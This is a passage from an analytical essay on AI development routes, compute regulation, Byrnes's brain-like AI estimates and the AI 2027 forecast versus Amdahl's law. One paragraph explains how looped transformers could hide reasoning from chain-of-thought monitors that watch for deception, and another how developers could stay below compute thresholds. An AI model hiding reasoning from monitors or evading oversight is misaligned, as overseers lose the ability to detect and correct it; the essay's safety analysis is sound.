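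Dropping the method is sensible when the chain is inherent to the problem, typical cases are about as hard as the worst ones, and no larger system needs the answers. An individual researcher may lose little by moving on, but if everyone does, the field loses the people who know the method. Neural networks survived decades without suitable hardware because a few groups kept working on them. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative. That is a reason for public funders to support a few groups whose methods don't suit current chips.

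### Safety work and regulation if few routes remain

Most AI safety researchers study large neural networks that learn from text and reason in words. If the other routes stall, the first human-level AI will probably be one of these. Methods for testing, monitoring and interpreting today's models would then have a good chance of working on it, and the small field of AI safety wouldn't have to divide its effort among symbolic reasoners, evolved programs and brain emulations.

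This has limits, because one route covers many designs. Looped transformers are still neural networks that train on parallel chips, but they move serial steps out of the written chain of thought and into the network's internal values. A monitor that checks the chain of thought for signs of deception would have less to read. Some safety methods could therefore stop working even if no new route appeared.

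Dependence on parallel hardware helps regulators because large clusters are hard to hide. The biggest sites use more than a gigawatt and take years to build, so a government can learn of them from construction permits, power contracts and chip sales. Few companies can afford one. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

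A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, then after four years a developer needs only 1/256 to 1/64 as much. A developer could then match a model that crossed the EU's threshold while staying far below it. Training methods that require only infrequent communication between groups of chips, such as DiLoCo, might also let a developer split a run among smaller sites, although the total number of chips would stay about the same. Watching clusters is therefore better for finding the first developer to reach a given ability than for finding those who follow.

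### A cheap method that nobody has found yet

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, rejects the premise behind both consequences. He doesn't expect language models ever to manage large projects alone, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year. Humans can do this, which he takes as proof that a different learning method exists. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 100 million similar units running more or less the same learning algorithm. Since the design has to fit into a small genome, he expects that algorithm to be fairly simple.

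Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is about 2 × 10²² operations, which ten H100s running at their full rated speed would complete in about 23 days. Byrnes also thinks that once the method did anything impressive, it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

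If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and knowing where the large data centres are would help only slightly. Regulators would also find it very hard to stop researchers from publishing small experiments. Safety researchers would have to prepare for brain-like AI while it still looked unimportant.

Byrnes's method doesn't depend on faster serial processors. He expects the training to parallelise well, and the brain also has slow parts that work in parallel. His method would be another surviving route, but one that needs little hardware. The estimate of how much hardware it needs rests largely on his views about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the post, so it is a much weaker guide than a measurement would be.

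Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the strongest reply in the discussion under the post. He argued that even if a new method appears, its early versions will be inefficient and will first become useful on large clusters. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple idea can also take a long time to work out. He estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which still took many years to develop. He also estimated, from the record of DeepMind's Go programs, that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

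Byrnes answered that early versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so they would look unimpressive until the method was almost complete. That could delay investment, but owners of large clusters could still run a promising method at thousands of times the scale of a gaming card as soon as they noticed it. Greenblatt therefore argues convincingly that they would probably get there first. That would give regulators some warning but no lasting control, because the method could later spread to small groups. Some safety researchers should study brain-like learning now, since watching clusters would not reveal progress on it.

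### What more AI researchers can and cannot speed up

In Greenblatt's scenario, AI systems do much of the research on AI. A developer could run thousands of these systems at once, so how much they achieve depends on how far the research can be split among them.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that must happen one after another. For example, engineers couldn't invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel could have hired twice as many researchers, though not easily, to try to release new chips twice as fast, but it didn't. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on earlier ones.

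Computers can perform far more steps in sequence than people. If humans had talked without pause for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² statements. A processor from 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ sequential instructions in a day. But faster thinking speeds up a field only if thinking is the bottleneck. Mathematicians depend mostly on their own thoughts, while astronomers wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky points out that if a laboratory closes at night, its progress must be limited more by its researchers than by its instruments. AI companies run their clusters day and night, so by this test AI research, like astronomy, appears to be limited more by equipment than by thinking.

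For a project that proceeds in rounds,

total time = rounds × (thinking time + experiment time).

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, split into 50 rounds that each have a week of thinking and a week of experiments. Researchers who think a thousand times faster would finish in just over 50 weeks. A thousand copies of them could test more ideas in each round, if they had enough chips, but they would still wait a week for the results. Further gains have to come from needing fewer rounds. If better choices cut the 50 rounds to five, the project would take just over five weeks. Yudkowsky considers such large savings plausible because he thinks people learn far less from existing data than they could.

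### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depends on very large savings. Its forecast divides the path from the AI of early 2025 to superintelligence into five milestones. The second is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. For each of the three steps after that, the forecast estimates how long people would need without AI help or more computing power, then adjusts for how much AI systems doing the research would speed it up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, by the software engineer Steve Newman, lists the median estimates. The last column below is calculated from them by division.

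| Step | People alone | Speed-up at the start | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 0.7 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 0.8 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 0.4 years |

Newman objects that such speed-ups are possible only if nearly every part of the work gets faster. AI research includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and some will be harder to automate than others. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives an example with 200 activities. If AI hardly helps with ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times faster.

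How much this matters depends on how much of the work can't be sped up. If all of it can, the three steps take about 1.8 years. If 1% can't, they take at least 2.4 years, which hardly changes the forecast. If 10% can't, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold, and the steps take at least 12 years.

*AI 2027* anticipated the objection. It argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up at all, progress can still more than double, because AI can choose better experiments. In the formula above, this means fewer rounds. Newman replied that good judgement about experiments is an advanced skill that would probably arrive late, and that better choices can't make up for every bottleneck.

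One commenter on Newman's post countered that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best pure mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would surely speed up the field more than 1,000-fold, even though mathematics also consists of many activities. Newman later conceded, in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, that he had misunderstood the milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to match the best people at nearly everything the work involves, which would leave few human bottlenecks. He still found the highest speed-ups hard to believe.

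The counterexample from mathematics answers the point about many activities, but mathematics, unlike AI research, needs no experiments. The same commenter thought computation was the more serious limit on AI research. How much it limits research depends on how long the experiments take. A laboratory that can test an idea in an hour has time for 8,760 successive tests a year, while one that must train a model for three months has time for four. But short tests can mislead, because some improvements, such as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, show their full value only at large scale.
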